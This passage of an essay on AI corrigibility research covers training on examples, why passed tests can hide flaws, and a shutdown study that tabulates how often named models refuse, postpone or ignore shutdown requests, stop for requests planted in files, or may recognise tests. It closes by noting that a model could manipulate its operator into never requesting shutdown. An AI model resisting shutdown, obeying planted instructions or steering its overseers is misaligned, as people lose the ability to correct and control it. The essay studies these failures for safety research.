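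Harms argued that developers would have to approximate his formula anyway, so they might as well have a model imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. He trusts people to recognise subtle incorrigibility in a concrete situation more than he trusts an approximated equation to give good results. The model might then pick up the gist of corrigibility without a definition.

A reader asked Harms how he would choose examples of not manipulating people when both of them were confused about what manipulation means. The reader worried that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that chance would determine which one the model learned. Harms accepted that the examples would be a hodgepodge at first. He would begin with a small set of familiar tasks, try to list every form manipulation could take in them, and train the model to be passive everywhere else. Developers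 could then relax the passivity one area at a time.

Potham and Harms's 2025 research plan proposes fine-tuning on examples, learning from human or AI feedback, attacks by testers who try to provoke incorrigible behaviour, and reinforcement learning on a "mathematically specified corrigibility reward function". For the reward function, it cites Harms's formalism, which he had said should not be at the heart of any training process. They plan to test these methods on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. One test would give a model detailed instructions for dealing with outsiders, then check whether it follows a later, conflicting order from its principal. The plan reports no results.

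Its examples use an invented word, "anapartistic", because language models already associate "corrigibility" with ethics and with balancing many people's interests. In one example of anapartistic behaviour, an agent finds the refrigerator door open, closes it to stop the food spoiling, and tells the principal. In another example, the principal orders the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. This is not anapartistic, because the agent was pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it.

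A model could learn a wrong rule that fits both examples, such as that unrequested actions are fine if the agent reports them. It might then give away the cans and say so. A third example could exclude that rule, but any finite set of examples will still fit some wrong rules, and the developers also have to notice which ones.

Another reader defended formal work even if developers train only on examples. The reader quoted a retrospective on the 2015 research, which makes a comparison with teaching addition. Someone who knows that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, but doesn't know what addition is in general, will struggle to choose good training examples or to test whether a student has understood. Similarly, a definition of corrigibility could help developers judge a trained system even if they don't use it as the reward.

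Harms's own formula supports this reply in one respect, because it was precise enough for a small calculation to refute it, and nobody can refute a collection of examples that cleanly. But a formula used as a test can still be wrong. His would have ranked an agent that ruins the world above one that obeys.

### Near misses and fading signals

Much of Harms's hope for corrigibility rested on being able to recover from mistakes. An imperfectly corrigible agent might notice that it was starting to scheme, leave a note for its developers and shut itself down. They could then improve it, perhaps with its help. Paul Christiano had compared this process to a ball rolling into a broad basin, suggesting that an agent that starts out nearly corrigible becomes more so. In the essay that withdrew the formula, Harms also became less confident that this would happen.

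Harms now thinks the picture confuses two kinds of closeness. Two agents can be almost equally corrigible in their behaviour but work very differently inside. Suppose that no neural network can be perfectly corrigible but that some can come close. Developers with a nearly corrigible network are close to their goal in behaviour, but to reach it they would have to build an almost entirely different kind of system. A change that large could just as easily make things worse. Harms says he had assumed without good reason that small improvements would work, though he doesn't claim to know that they will fail.

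His other doubt concerns the signals developers use to detect problems. An engineer who hears an engine grinding can adjust it until the noise stops, but the engine may still be faulty. Normally she finds out by using it, but with a sufficiently powerful AI, that could lead to an irreversible catastrophe.

Suppose an AI has 100 flaws and the available tests detect 60 of them. The developers change the AI until it passes every test. If each change removes a flaw, 40 remain, and the tests detect none of them. If half the changes only hide the symptom, 70 remain, but the test results are the same. In this example, the developers are the optimiser and passed tests are their proxy.

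New kinds of tests can restore the signal for a while. Harms thinks developers need a good theory of how minds work to choose those tests, and that without one they will produce something that looks increasingly safe without being safe. He doesn't say how much theory would be enough.

### Measuring conduct

Tests of shutdown behaviour are the main evidence about current language models. Schlatter and colleagues put a shutdown script where models could tamper with it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used a method that works with almost any task. They record an AI agent at work, cut the record at some point, insert a shutdown request and see what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

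The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two benchmarks of programming and command-line tasks and a set of recorded conversations with real developers. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in the conversations. In the conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. A common reason for non-compliance was that the model gave the task priority. One model treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to finish quickly.

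Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and some in which they planted a shutdown request inside a file or query result that the model read during its task. Nobody in charge had sent the planted requests, so here the right response was to carry on. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops for a planted request |
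| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low rate of non-compliance therefore doesn't guarantee the principal much control. In the shutdown game, where a working button gives her a power of 50, her power is 50 times the difference between how often the AI stops when she asks and how often it stops when she doesn't. If every compliant response counts as a stop, the rates without a signature check give her a power of about 48 over Gemini and 26 over Qwen. If a stranger plants a request in every task, her power over Gemini falls to about 9 and her power over Qwen stays at 26. This reverses the order of the two models, though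 the figures are rough because the planted requests all used one wording and the genuine ones used six.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2. For the developer conversations it was 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. This makes the conversations better evidence, although the judges' estimates don't show whether the tested models recognised the test.

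The tests measure only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives, and the model's only goals in them are the tasks it was already doing. As Biyani and colleagues point out, a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They suggest letting models influence whether and when the request comes. Such tests would reveal a disabled button or an intercepted message, but not persuasion, because a transcript doesn't show whether the operator would have made the request if the model hadn't influenced her.
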